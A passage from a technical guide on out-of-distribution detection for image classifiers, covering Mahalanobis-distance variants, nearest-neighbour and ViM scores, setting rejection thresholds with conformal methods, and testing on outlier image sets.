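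Shrinkage reduces the contrast between directions. In the two-feature example, ρ = 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44. The squared distances become 4.2 for (4, 0) and 9.1 for (0, 2), instead of 4 and 16. At ρ = 1 they are 7.5 and 1.9, which is the same order as Euclidean distance gives. Shrinkage also assigns the same variance to every zero-variance direction, because the training images contain no information to distinguish those directions.

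Rippel and colleagues used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for their defect detector. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also applied shrinkage to the features of a frozen network and found that it had little effect on overall performance. Shrinkage makes the calculation possible with few images, but it is unlikely to recover the accuracy that a large image set would give.

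With dimension reduction, the developer instead keeps only the k directions with the most variance, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), and computes the distance within them. This misses any outlier that stands out only in the discarded directions. In the example, keeping only the first feature gives the point (0, 2) a distance of zero.

How much this matters varies by task. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), two directions were enough for an AUROC of 90% on medical scans. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) tested a model that gives each class its own covariance, linked to the others by a shared prior, and found that rejection stopped improving at about 128 dimensions. A simpler version, which keeps a variance for each dimension but ignores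 correlations, beat a single shared covariance matrix on related outliers at every size tested. It needs far fewer estimates per class and may suit small datasets.

Janiak and colleagues found that some ImageNet networks reached nearly their best FPR95 with a few high-variance feature directions, while a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K depended mainly on the low-variance ones. The study used more than a million training images, enough to estimate small variances well. With 1,000 images, the smallest estimated variances are mostly noise, so discarding the directions they belong to is more likely to help.

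A global covariance needs no class labels, because the developer fits one average and one matrix to all the images. This barely helps with the shortage of images. With 1,000 images, the matrix can have a rank of 999 instead of 990, so it still needs shrinkage or a similar adjustment. Barkley and colleagues added a small constant to every variance for their label-free scores on frozen DINOv3 features. A global covariance also treats differences between classes as ordinary spread, so an outlier midway between two classes can look typical.

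### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance often does poorly on new classes from the same subject. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed subtracting the global distance from the class distance:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD_0(z)

where MD_0 uses the average and covariance of all training images together. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the subtracted term as a model of the background distribution. In a direction that does not help to tell the classes apart, the class and global averages agree and so do the variances, so the two terms cancel. What remains comes from the directions that separate the classes.

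For example, two equally common classes might have averages at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and the same covariance, diag(4, 0.25). The global average is then at the origin, and the global covariance is diag(13, 0.25), because the gap between the classes adds 9 to the first variance.

| Point | Class distance | Global distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
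| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| (3, 2), far off in the second direction | 16 | 16.69 | −0.69 |

Relative distance singles out the midway point, which might be a new breed that shares features with two known ones. But it gives (3, 2) the same value as the centre of a class, so it would accept an unrelated outlier that differs from the known images only in directions irrelevant to the classes. Using relative distance to detect related outliers can therefore remove the evidence needed to detect unrelated ones, such as a photo of a car in a dataset of leaves.

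The mixed results on real networks fit this. Janiak and colleagues found that relative distance helped most in networks not yet fine-tuned on ImageNet, whose features contain a lot of variation unrelated to the ImageNet classes. For a ConvNeXtV2 network, Müller and Hein found that it lowered FPR95 slightly on NINCO, a hand-checked set of outliers for ImageNet, from 30.3% to 28.1%, but raised it on textures from 30.4% to 33.2%. For SwinV2-B, a transformer, relative distance helped on both sets.

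### Normalising the features

Müller and Hein traced many failures of Mahalanobis distance to the length of the feature vectors. If each class followed a normal distribution with the shared covariance, the lengths within a class would vary little. In SwinV2-B, they varied widely within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they belonged to a known class, so the detector accepted many outliers.

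Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance, and does the same to each new image. On NINCO, this reduced the FPR95 of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also fixed some failures on synthetic images, such as plain black or single-colour pictures, which tend to produce short feature vectors. For SwinV2-B, plain Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such tests, but with normalised features it accepted fewer than 10% in every test.

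Across 44 ImageNet networks and five outlier sets, normalisation lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It made three networks worse: an ordinary ResNet-50, which went from 49.5% to 52.0%, and two transformers whose feature lengths already needed little correction. On CIFAR-100, the average over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Janiak and colleagues made the normalisation adjustable by dividing each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. They chose β using the number of directions in which the ID features vary locally and how quickly the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest. Over 12 ImageNet transformers, average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β.

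The last gain is small, and the selection looks hard to apply to small datasets. It measures local variation from each image's 50 nearest neighbours, and in a dataset with 20 images per class, some of those neighbours must come from other classes. Ordinary normalisation requires no estimates from the data, so a small dataset does not make it less reliable.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

A score can also avoid the covariance matrix altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, divide each feature vector by its length, measure the Euclidean distance from a new image to every training image, and use the distance to the k-th nearest one. For normalised vectors a and b,

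‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them, so the method ranks training images by how closely their features point in the same direction.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about how the features of a class are distributed. Sun and colleagues tested their features statistically and rejected the hypothesis that each class was normally distributed. A class of leaves photographed both indoors and outdoors, for example, might form two clusters, with the class average in the empty space between them. An image at that average would get the most typical score possible under Mahalanobis distance, but not under nearest-neighbour distance.

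Nearest-neighbour distance, however, gives all directions in feature space equal weight, so it cannot make use of directions in which known images hardly vary. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it had an average FPR95 of 29.2% over five outlier sets, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was better on photographs of house numbers (9.2% compared with 28.0%) but much worse on scenes (83.5% compared with 47.8%).

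Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Those values are far too large for a small dataset. If a class has 20 images, the 50th neighbour of an image from that class belongs to another class, so the score measures the distance between classes instead of how well the image fits its own. With k = 1, a single mislabelled photograph can make a region of feature space look familiar. A reasonable range to try is about 3 to 10, with k below the number of images in the smallest class.

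The ResNet-50 features of 1,000 images take up only about 8 megabytes, and searching them takes little time compared with running the backbone. The same search has already proved effective against ImageNet-like outliers on frozen networks.

### Combining features with logits

Some outliers are easy to spot in the features and hard to spot in the logits, and others are the reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources by adding an extra logit for "unknown". *In or Out?* (2023) sets out the calculation:

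1. Shift the features so that the final layer's constants drop out, then find the D directions in which the training features are largest. These form the principal space.
2. For each image, take the part of the shifted feature vector that lies outside this space, called the residual r.
3. Multiply its length by a constant α to get the virtual logit ℓ_0 = α‖r‖. The constant α is the sum of the largest logits of the training images divided by the sum of their residual lengths.
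4. Add ℓ_0 to the ordinary logits and apply the softmax. The probability p_0 of the virtual class is high for outliers.

A little algebra shows what the combination does. With E(x) for the energy at a temperature of 1,

log[p_0 / (1 − p_0)] = α‖r‖ + E(x)

so ViM ranks images by the scaled residual plus the energy. Suppose an image has logits of 10, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and therefore an energy of about −10. If its virtual logit is 6, the probability of "unknown" is about 2%. If the virtual logit is 14, it is about 98%, even though the class logits have not changed.

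Small training sets cause problems here too, because the features of 1,000 images span at most 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions in a ResNet-50's feature space. If D is 1,000, the training images have no residual and the formula for α divides by zero. If D is somewhat smaller, their residuals are still shorter than those of new ID images, which makes α too large. A developer can reduce this error by choosing a small D and computing α from held-out images.

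### Which score suits which network

In *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?* (2022), Kim, Lee and Chung tested four detectors on convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They used "pre-trained" to mean a finished classifier that the detector leaves unchanged. They also trained a network on only 500 CIFAR-10 images per class. With properly resized scenes as outliers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 87.9% with the full training set to 52.3% with the smaller one, while that of softmax confidence fell from 90.2% to 78.1%.

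The reduced set still had 5,000 images for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so the last layer's covariance matrix was invertible. Part of the damage must therefore have come from the network learning poorer features, a problem that pretraining on ImageNet should lessen. The study also showed that poorly resized images can make results misleading. On an older version of the scenes, in which resizing had left artificial noise, Mahalanobis distance reached 99.6% with the full training set and still reached 97.1% with the reduced one.

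Müller and Hein's tests cover newer networks, with ImageNet as the ID set. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five outlier sets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive | SwinV2-B | ViT-B/16 | Mean of 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.0% | 54.0% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 53.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 67.8% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 48.9% |
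| ViM | 53.1% | 72.0% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 90.2% | 36.9% | 30.8% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 34.9% |

The contrastive ResNet-50 was trained to place images of the same class close together. It has the same design as the ordinary ResNet-50, but plain Mahalanobis distance was the best of these scores on the contrastive network and almost useless on the ordinary one. The ordinary network's 80.9% accuracy suggests a newer training recipe, which may explain why energy failed so badly on it. Mahalanobis++ was close to the best score in every column, so it is a safer choice for an untested network.

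Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID set in CLIP's feature space, and trained each configuration five times.

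Their main measure was the risk of accepting an image and giving it a wrong label, averaged over possible acceptance rates. By this measure, the best family of scores changed with both the network and the outliers:

| Task | VGG-13 from scratch | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | Scores from the class probabilities | Scores from the class probabilities |
| Near outliers | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
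| Middle outliers | Similarity to class averages, distance to decision boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error from a non-linear form of PCA |
| Far outliers | Similarity to class averages, distance to decision boundaries, neighbour-weighted energy | Residual, ViM and a score that measures how easily the final layer could fit any label |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate which scores work best to how tightly each class's features cluster around their average and how closely the final layer's weights align with those averages. Both properties were strong in VGG-13, where scores based on class averages and boundaries did well. The fine-tuned transformers showed both only weakly, and scores based on the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training features did better. Normalisation improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer,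 but the normalised score rarely ranked among the best.

They also trained a model that uses the geometry of a network's features, and no outliers, to predict a shortlist of good scores. The model worked when they moved from VGG-13 to ResNet-18. For fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. A developer who fine-tunes a transformer therefore still has to compare scores on actual outliers.

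The transformer results come closest to the case of a specialised classifier, but each of these image sets has at least 50,000 training images. The residual scores that did well on the transformer rely on an estimate of the directions in which the ID features vary little, and that estimate is much less reliable with 1,000 images.

### Collecting statistics for a new subject without tuning

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, adapt a frozen network to a new subject using only class averages and a reduced covariance matrix. The name stands for "reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance". Their method has four steps:

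1. Run the labelled training images through the network once and compute the class averages and the shared covariance matrix.
2. Find the directions of the matrix and sort them by variance.
3. Keep the fewest directions that together hold 95% of the total variance. If the smallest variance kept is less than 1% of the largest, keep enough directions to hold 99% instead.
4. Measure Mahalanobis distance in the remaining directions. The nearest class gives the label, and a distance above the threshold means rejection.

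With the fixed rule in step 3, the developer doesn't have to search for the right number of directions. The rule also excludes every direction with zero variance, so the matrix is always invertible.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three CLIP-type networks, each with between 512 and 768 features. One of their ID sets was MIDOG, which contains images of dividing cells, look-alike cells and background tissue from breast cancer samples. The networks knew little about this subject: matching images to captions classified 22% to 31% of them correctly. ReMaD's nearest-average rule classified 81% to 84%. The AUROCs for plain Mahalanobis distance, followed by ReMaD, were:

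| ID set and outliers | OpenAI CLIP | SigLIP2 | MetaCLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, related | 64.0%, 65.8% | 70.6%, 73.6% | 73.9%, 75.9% |
| ImageNet, unrelated | 77.4%, 82.5% | 85.6%, 90.5% | 82.8%, 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, related | 85.9%, 86.7% | 86.7%, 87.4% | 84.0%, 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 98.6%, 98.3% | 95.4%, 95.6% | 99.5%, 99.7% |
| MIDOG, related | 88.1%, 88.7% | 80.8%, 81.8% | 87.8%, 88.1% |

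The reduction improved results on unrelated outliers by five to eight points for ImageNet and made little difference elsewhere. Both methods were already above 99% on unrelated outliers for MIDOG. Euclidean distance reached only 60.0% to 75.8% on the related outliers, so most of the benefit on the medical images came from Mahalanobis distance itself.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar benefit from projecting features onto the directions in which they vary most. Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. By contrast, Rippel and colleagues found that the low-variance directions reveal defects. The kind of anomaly may explain the difference. A scratch on a metal part is a subtle change to an otherwise normal picture, and may well show up only in directions where normal pictures hardly vary. A car or a texture differs from normal pictures in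 many more ways, so a detector can still catch it without some of those directions.

ReMaD's comparison omits Mahalanobis++, nearest-neighbour distance, ViM and shrinkage, so it does not show that dropping directions is the best remedy. The method also needs a reasonably large training set, and Bolluyt and Comaniciu leave very small ones to future work. With 50 images in five classes, the covariance matrix has at most 45 directions with nonzero variance, and the rule would choose only from those, regardless of how many are needed to represent the subject.

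For a very small training set, nearest-neighbour distance on normalised features is the simplest score to start with, because it requires no covariance estimate. With about 1,000 images, Mahalanobis++ with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage becomes a serious alternative. Its covariance estimate is more reliable when the backbone has 768 features instead of 2,048, though 1,000 images are still few for estimating a 768 × 768 matrix. Both scores use the same stored features, so the developer can compare them in minutes.

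## Setting the rejection threshold

Developers rarely have a sample of the outliers that users will submit, so they usually set the threshold τ from ID images alone, by choosing what share of those images they are willing to reject by mistake.

### A low quantile of held-out scores

The procedure has three steps:

1. Set aside n ID images before training.
2. After fine-tuning, compute the score of each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
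3. Use the k-th lowest score as τ. For a target of 5%, k is 5% of n + 1, rounded down.

With 100 held-out images, k is 5. Four of the images score below τ and the fifth lies exactly on it.

With nearest-neighbour distance, as with Mahalanobis distance, a threshold set on the training images rejects too many new ID images. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured this in 96 combinations of network and dataset, covering images, text and documents. At a target rejection rate of 10%, thresholds set on training data rejected 19.4% of new ID inputs on average, compared with 10.0% for thresholds set on held-out data.

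Reusing validation images to set the threshold is a milder problem. In *AgriSense*, Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026) trained plant-disease classifiers with 38 labels and used the same 4,910 validation images to pick each network's final weights and set its threshold. They aimed to reject 5% of known images, and the trained classifiers rejected between 5.0% and 6.1% of those in the test set.

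The same thresholds gave very different results on outliers. On photographs of 19 crops missing from the training labels, a fully fine-tuned vision transformer accepted 0.45% of the images, while a linear probe on a frozen ResNet-50 accepted 61%. A threshold set on ID images controls only how often ID images are falsely rejected. The 0.45% may overstate the transformer's ability to detect unfamiliar crops, because the outliers came from a different photo collection. On known diseases from that collection, the transformer gave the right label only 27% of the time, so it may have rejected the outliers partly because of the style of the photographs.

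### Uncertainty with few held-out images

The true false-rejection rate is the share of all future ID images that score below τ. It depends on which images the developer happened to hold out. To see how much, replace each held-out score with the share of the ID population that scores lower. If the scores are continuous, these n numbers are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the false-rejection rate is the k-th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which has

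mean = k/(n + 1)

variance = k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)]

For a target of 5%, this gives:

| Held-out images | k | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Range in 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 4.5 points | 0.3% to 13.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 1.5 points | 2.7% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |

A lower target rejection rate for in-distribution images requires more held-out images. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) notes that the spread in the actual rejection rate, relative to the target, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the target and the number of held-out images. Even with 1,600 held-out images, a threshold meant to reject 1% of in-distribution images could quite possibly reject more than 1.5%.

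The Beta distribution applies only if the held-out images are independent draws from the same population as future ID images. Ten photographs of one plant are not independent, so the effective n may be closer to the number of plants than to the number of photographs. The assumption that scores are continuous matters less. If several images tie at the threshold, a rule that accepts ties tends to reject fewer ID images than the formula predicts.

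With 100 images and k = 5, the true rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of draws. A developer who needs more assurance can choose a smaller k. At k = 2, the rate averages 2% and stays at or below 5% in 96% of draws, but the lower threshold lets more outliers through.

The case k = 1, where the threshold is the lowest held-out score, gives the smallest usable sample size. The false-rejection rate then exceeds a limit α only if none of the n held-out images falls in the lowest-scoring fraction α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires at least 59 images for α = 5% and at least 299 for α = 1%.

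*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applied the stricter rule to factory inspection, with 150 defect-free images and a limit of 10%. The rule gave k = 9 and an expected false-alarm rate of 6.0%. Average rates on new defect-free images ranged from 4.8% to 6.8% across detectors and imaging methods. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs reached 12.3%. The rule allows for an occasional unlucky sample like this one.

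### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out data to give statistical guarantees for any trained model. For outliers, it converts the score of a new image x into a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out images that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

If three of 99 held-out images score no higher than x, p(x) is 4%. The developer rejects x when p(x) is at most α. This is equivalent to the quantile rule with k equal to α(n + 1) rounded down.

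The probability of wrongly rejecting a new in-distribution image is at most α if the image is exchangeable with the n held-out images, meaning that it is as likely as any of them to have any given rank among the n + 1 scores. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a developer with fewer than 19 held-out images cannot reject any image at α = 5%.

This probability is an average over all the held-out samples that the developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that it may therefore not hold for a researcher with an unlucky sample. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, raise the same objection for models that predict physical quantities. The smaller k described above gives a guarantee for the sample the developer has.

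Neither version covers outliers. A score made of random numbers would satisfy both, while accepting about 95% of outliers at a target of 5%.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends fixing the threshold and then measuring its performance on a separate audit set. A small audit set leaves considerable uncertainty in this measurement. For example, if the classifier rejects 10 of 200 audit images, the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate runs from 2.4% to 9.0%.

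### Cross-validation and per-class thresholds

Holding out 100 of 300 images removes a third of the training data, which cross-validation avoids. The developer divides the images into, say, five parts, fine-tunes a network on four of them and scores the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every image a score from a network that did not train on it. The threshold is a low quantile of all 300 scores. Photographs of the same plant or animal should stay in the same part.

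The exact guarantee no longer applies, because the scores come from five networks and the developer usually deploys a sixth, trained on all the images. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes variants that keep all five networks and combine their scores for each new image. These variants have better theoretical support but need five times the computation per image.

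Leave-one-out scores require much less computation when the backbone is frozen. With nearest-neighbour distance, the developer can compare each of the n stored feature vectors with all the others, which gives one score per vector without any retraining.

A single threshold can also reject some known classes more often than others. In the plant-disease study, the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 rejected 5.5% of all known test images but only 2.0% of healthy blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) proposes a separate threshold for each predicted class.

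Small datasets seldom have enough images to set a separate threshold for each class. With 20 held-out images in a class, the false-rejection rate for that class could easily be anywhere from near zero to 14%. A five-class leaf classifier with 100 held-out images per class could use separate thresholds, but a 120-breed dog classifier would do better with one threshold for all breeds, or one for each group of similar breeds.

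### How the share of outliers changes the outcome

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common outliers are, but a classifier's results in use do. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and its FPR95 is 30.6%, a figure from a study covered under "Training with outlier images".

| | 1% outliers | 50% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers rejected | 69 | 3,470 |
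| ID images rejected | 495 | 250 |
| Outliers accepted | 31 | 1,530 |
| ID images accepted | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Outliers among rejected images | 12% | 93% |
| Outliers among accepted images | 0.3% | 24% |

When outliers are rare, nearly nine in ten rejections are mistakes, but users can trust the accepted images. Almost every rejection is correct when half the images are outliers, but about a quarter of the accepted images are then outliers with meaningless labels.

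In general, if outliers make up a share π of the images, the classifier rejects a share D of outliers and a share R of ID images, and the proportion of rejections that are outliers is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)R]

If 1% of images were outliers, R would have to fall to 0.7% for half the rejections to be outliers, even if D stayed at 69%. Establishing with 95% confidence that R is that low takes more than 400 held-out images.

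In tests on detecting AI-generated images, *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) measured a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high for an ensemble as for one detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of that detector's alerts would be correct, compared with only 13% of the ensemble's.

AUROC also doesn't show the effect of an uncertain threshold. Across three random splits of the data, the AUROC of one of Deng's detectors averaged 97.4% and varied by only about 0.6 points, but the share of small defects the detector caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. Each split changed the detector's reference images as well as the threshold, so the threshold may not account for the whole range.

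If the developer processes images in batches, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can directly control the share of rejections that are mistaken. It sorts the p-values of m images in ascending order, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jα/m, and rejects the first j images. Bates and colleagues proved that the expected share of mistaken rejections is then at most α, again on average over held-out samples. Rejecting 100 of 10,000 images with α at 20% requires p-values of 0.2% or less, which are impossible with fewer than 499 held-out images.

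### Weighing the two errors

The 95% acceptance rate is a convention from benchmarks. A better threshold depends on what each error costs. If rejecting an ID image costs c_r and accepting an outlier costs c_a, the expected cost per image is

(1 − π) · R · c_r + π · (1 − D) · c_a

In the example with 1% outliers, the threshold correctly rejects 69 outliers but also rejects 495 ID images. It is better than accepting everything only if accepting an outlier is at least seven times as harmful as rejecting an ID image. With 50% outliers, rejection is worthwhile even if accepting an outlier is only a tenth as harmful. In a dog-breed app, the user may just have to take another photograph after a false rejection. Labeling an unknown disease could do far more harm in a system that recommends a pesticide.

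Wrong labels on ID images also incur a loss. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule when all these losses count. The rule adds the expected loss from a wrong label to a weighted ratio of the image's likelihood among outliers to its likelihood among ID images, and rejects the image if the sum exceeds the loss assigned to a rejection. Without outliers, this becomes the classical reject option, of which Chow's rule is the best-known case.

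These calculations need D and π, which the developer can only guess before deployment. The developer can measure D on several kinds of outlier and compare thresholds over a plausible range of π. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) suggests using misclassified held-out images as stand-ins for outliers. In its tests, this always gave a higher threshold than the best one for real outliers, so it rejected more ID images than necessary. Small datasets also provide few of these stand-ins, since a classifier with 93% accuracy misclassifies only about seven of 100 held-out images.

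### Thresholds after a change of camera or site

The guarantees fail if future ID images come from a different population than the held-out ones. Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold rejects 5% of ID images. If a new camera lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the false-rejection rate rises to 12.6%, and with a drop of a full standard deviation it rises to 26%.

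Randomly held-out images do not show how well a rejection threshold will work at a new site. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for recognising British mammals, warns that such models tend to learn features of the cameras as well as the animals, and that good results on held-out photographs do not show that the model will work elsewhere. A developer with images from several sites can set a more realistic threshold for a new one by holding out whole sites.

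*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested how changes in image quality affect a detector of adversarial images, with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless CIFAR-10 images. Mild changes in brightness and contrast made little difference, but the detector flagged too many harmless images after severe pixelation or added noise. Recomputing the threshold from images with the same change brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five conditions tested. Each new threshold used a large sample of about 5,000 images.

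A rising rejection rate can mean that the threshold no longer fits or that users are submitting more outliers. Balachandran proved that unlabelled scores are not always enough to tell which, because ID images with lower scores and outliers that resemble unusual ID images can produce exactly the same stream of scores.

A developer can still limit false rejections without labels by assuming a maximum share of outliers. If outliers make up at most 20% of the stream, rejecting the lowest-scoring 4% of all images cannot reject more than 5% of the ID images, even if every rejected image is ID. Balachandran's method uses this principle but estimates the maximum share from the scores and adds a margin for sampling error. It kept the false-rejection rate below a 10% target in all 1,695 test conditions where the old threshold had drifted substantially. It typically caught about two-thirds as many outliers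 as a threshold set with labelled current data.

The method suits streams with few outliers. In the example with 20% outliers, the classifier could reject only a fifth of them even with a perfect score, because it is allowed to reject at most 4% of all images.

Labelled images remove this limitation. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses expert labels for some of the images seen during use to update the threshold and keep the share of accepted outliers below a chosen limit. For a small classifier, it may be enough to label about 100 ID images from the new camera or site and recompute the k-th lowest score. If the ID scores have fallen, the new threshold will be lower and will probably accept more outliers, so the developer should test it on outliers again.

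## Testing rejection on unrelated images

A developer who sets the threshold on ID images still has to test the classifier on outliers to find out how many it accepts. Unrelated outliers are easy to collect, since almost any public set of photographs on another subject will do, but a careless test can make rejection look much better or much worse than it is.

### Several sources of outliers

The same score can work well on one set of outliers and fail on another. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 on microscope images of colon tissue and tested it on eight unrelated image collections. They reverse the definition of FPR95, using it for the percentage of known images that a threshold rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers, so lower is still better. The FPR95 averages quoted earlier from this group follow the same convention.

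| Outliers | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| Scenes | 36.9% | 75.5% | 6.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 38.2% | 41.1% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 89.1% | 8.7% |
| House numbers | 63.5% | 77.4% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4% | 89.3% | 3.1% |
| Textures | 96.1% | 98.5% | 13.2% |

A developer who tested only on chest X-rays would conclude that softmax confidence works very well and beats Mahalanobis distance, while one who tested only on textures would conclude that softmax confidence is useless. It is also hard to guess beforehand which images will be hardest to reject. X-rays might have seemed the hardest, since they are the only other medical images in the list.

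An average over several outlier sets can hide a bad failure, so the developer should also report the worst result. *In or Out?* recommends reporting a separate result for each kind of outlier. It introduced NINCO, a hand-checked set with 64 kinds. The detector with the best average, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts. These outliers are related to ImageNet's sea lion and bagel classes, but an average can hide failures on unrelated images in the same way.

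A sensible first test set for a phone app contains images of things users are likely to photograph by accident, such as hands, floors and furniture. Testing on a few image collections unrelated to the task can then reveal weaknesses the developer did not expect.

### How many images to test

Suppose the classifier rejects all n images from one source. The calculation used earlier for the lowest held-out score then gives the largest acceptance rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

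p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the classifier rejects all n unrelated images in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its acceptance rate for such images is about 3/n. The limit is 1.0% for 300 images, 3.0% for 100, and 9.5% for 30. If the classifier accepts three of 300 images, the limit rises to about 2.6%. These limits assume that the images are independent, so 300 frames from one video count as far fewer than 300 images.

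The limit applies only to images from the source tested, so rejecting 300 images of cars doesn't show that the classifier will reject textures. If the 300 images include 60 from each of five sources, the 1% limit applies to an equal mixture of the five, but the limit for each source alone is 4.9%.

The number of sources matters too. Even if five sources were a random sample of everything users might submit, and the classifier passed on all five, it could still fail on up to 45% of other sources, according to the same formula with n = 5. For a fixed number of images, testing a few dozen from each of many sources is therefore usually better than testing thousands from one.

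### Keeping the test outliers out of tuning

Test results are too optimistic if the developer has used the same outliers to choose the score or its settings. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a test with three datasets to prevent this:

1. Train the classifier on the ID set.
2. Use a second set, the validation outliers, to choose the settings and threshold of the rejection rule.
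3. Measure rejection on a third set, the target outliers, which played no part in the choice.
4. Repeat with other combinations of validation and target sets, and average the results.

Networks trained to tell ID images directly from the validation outliers show why the third set matters. They were almost perfect on the two datasets they had learned from, but their average accuracy on a third set was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. They had learned what the validation outliers looked like, which helped little with other images. Even ODIN, the best method on larger and more varied images, averaged below 80% accuracy in this test.

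Holding back some images from the validation collection stops a fitted score from memorising individual pictures, but the score can still learn to recognise the collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compared this kind of test with a stricter split. For the first, the score was fitted on half of an outlier collection and tested on the other half. For the second, it was fitted on all but one of the collections and tested on the one left out.

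A linear score fitted to the features of 11 ImageNet networks had a mean AUROC of 98.9% the first way and 91.7% the second. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that needs no tuning. It did not necessarily fall further for fits with more parameters. It fell most when the score could depend on which known class an image was near, because each outlier collection tends to resemble particular classes.

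Lee and Kang found no such loss when they tuned a single constant on a separate validation collection, so a developer can probably use one collection to choose among a few standard scores. A developer who trains a new score on outliers needs to test it on collections that were absent from training. If the developer fixes the score in advance and sets the threshold from ID images, they don't need validation outliers.

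### Known classes among the outliers

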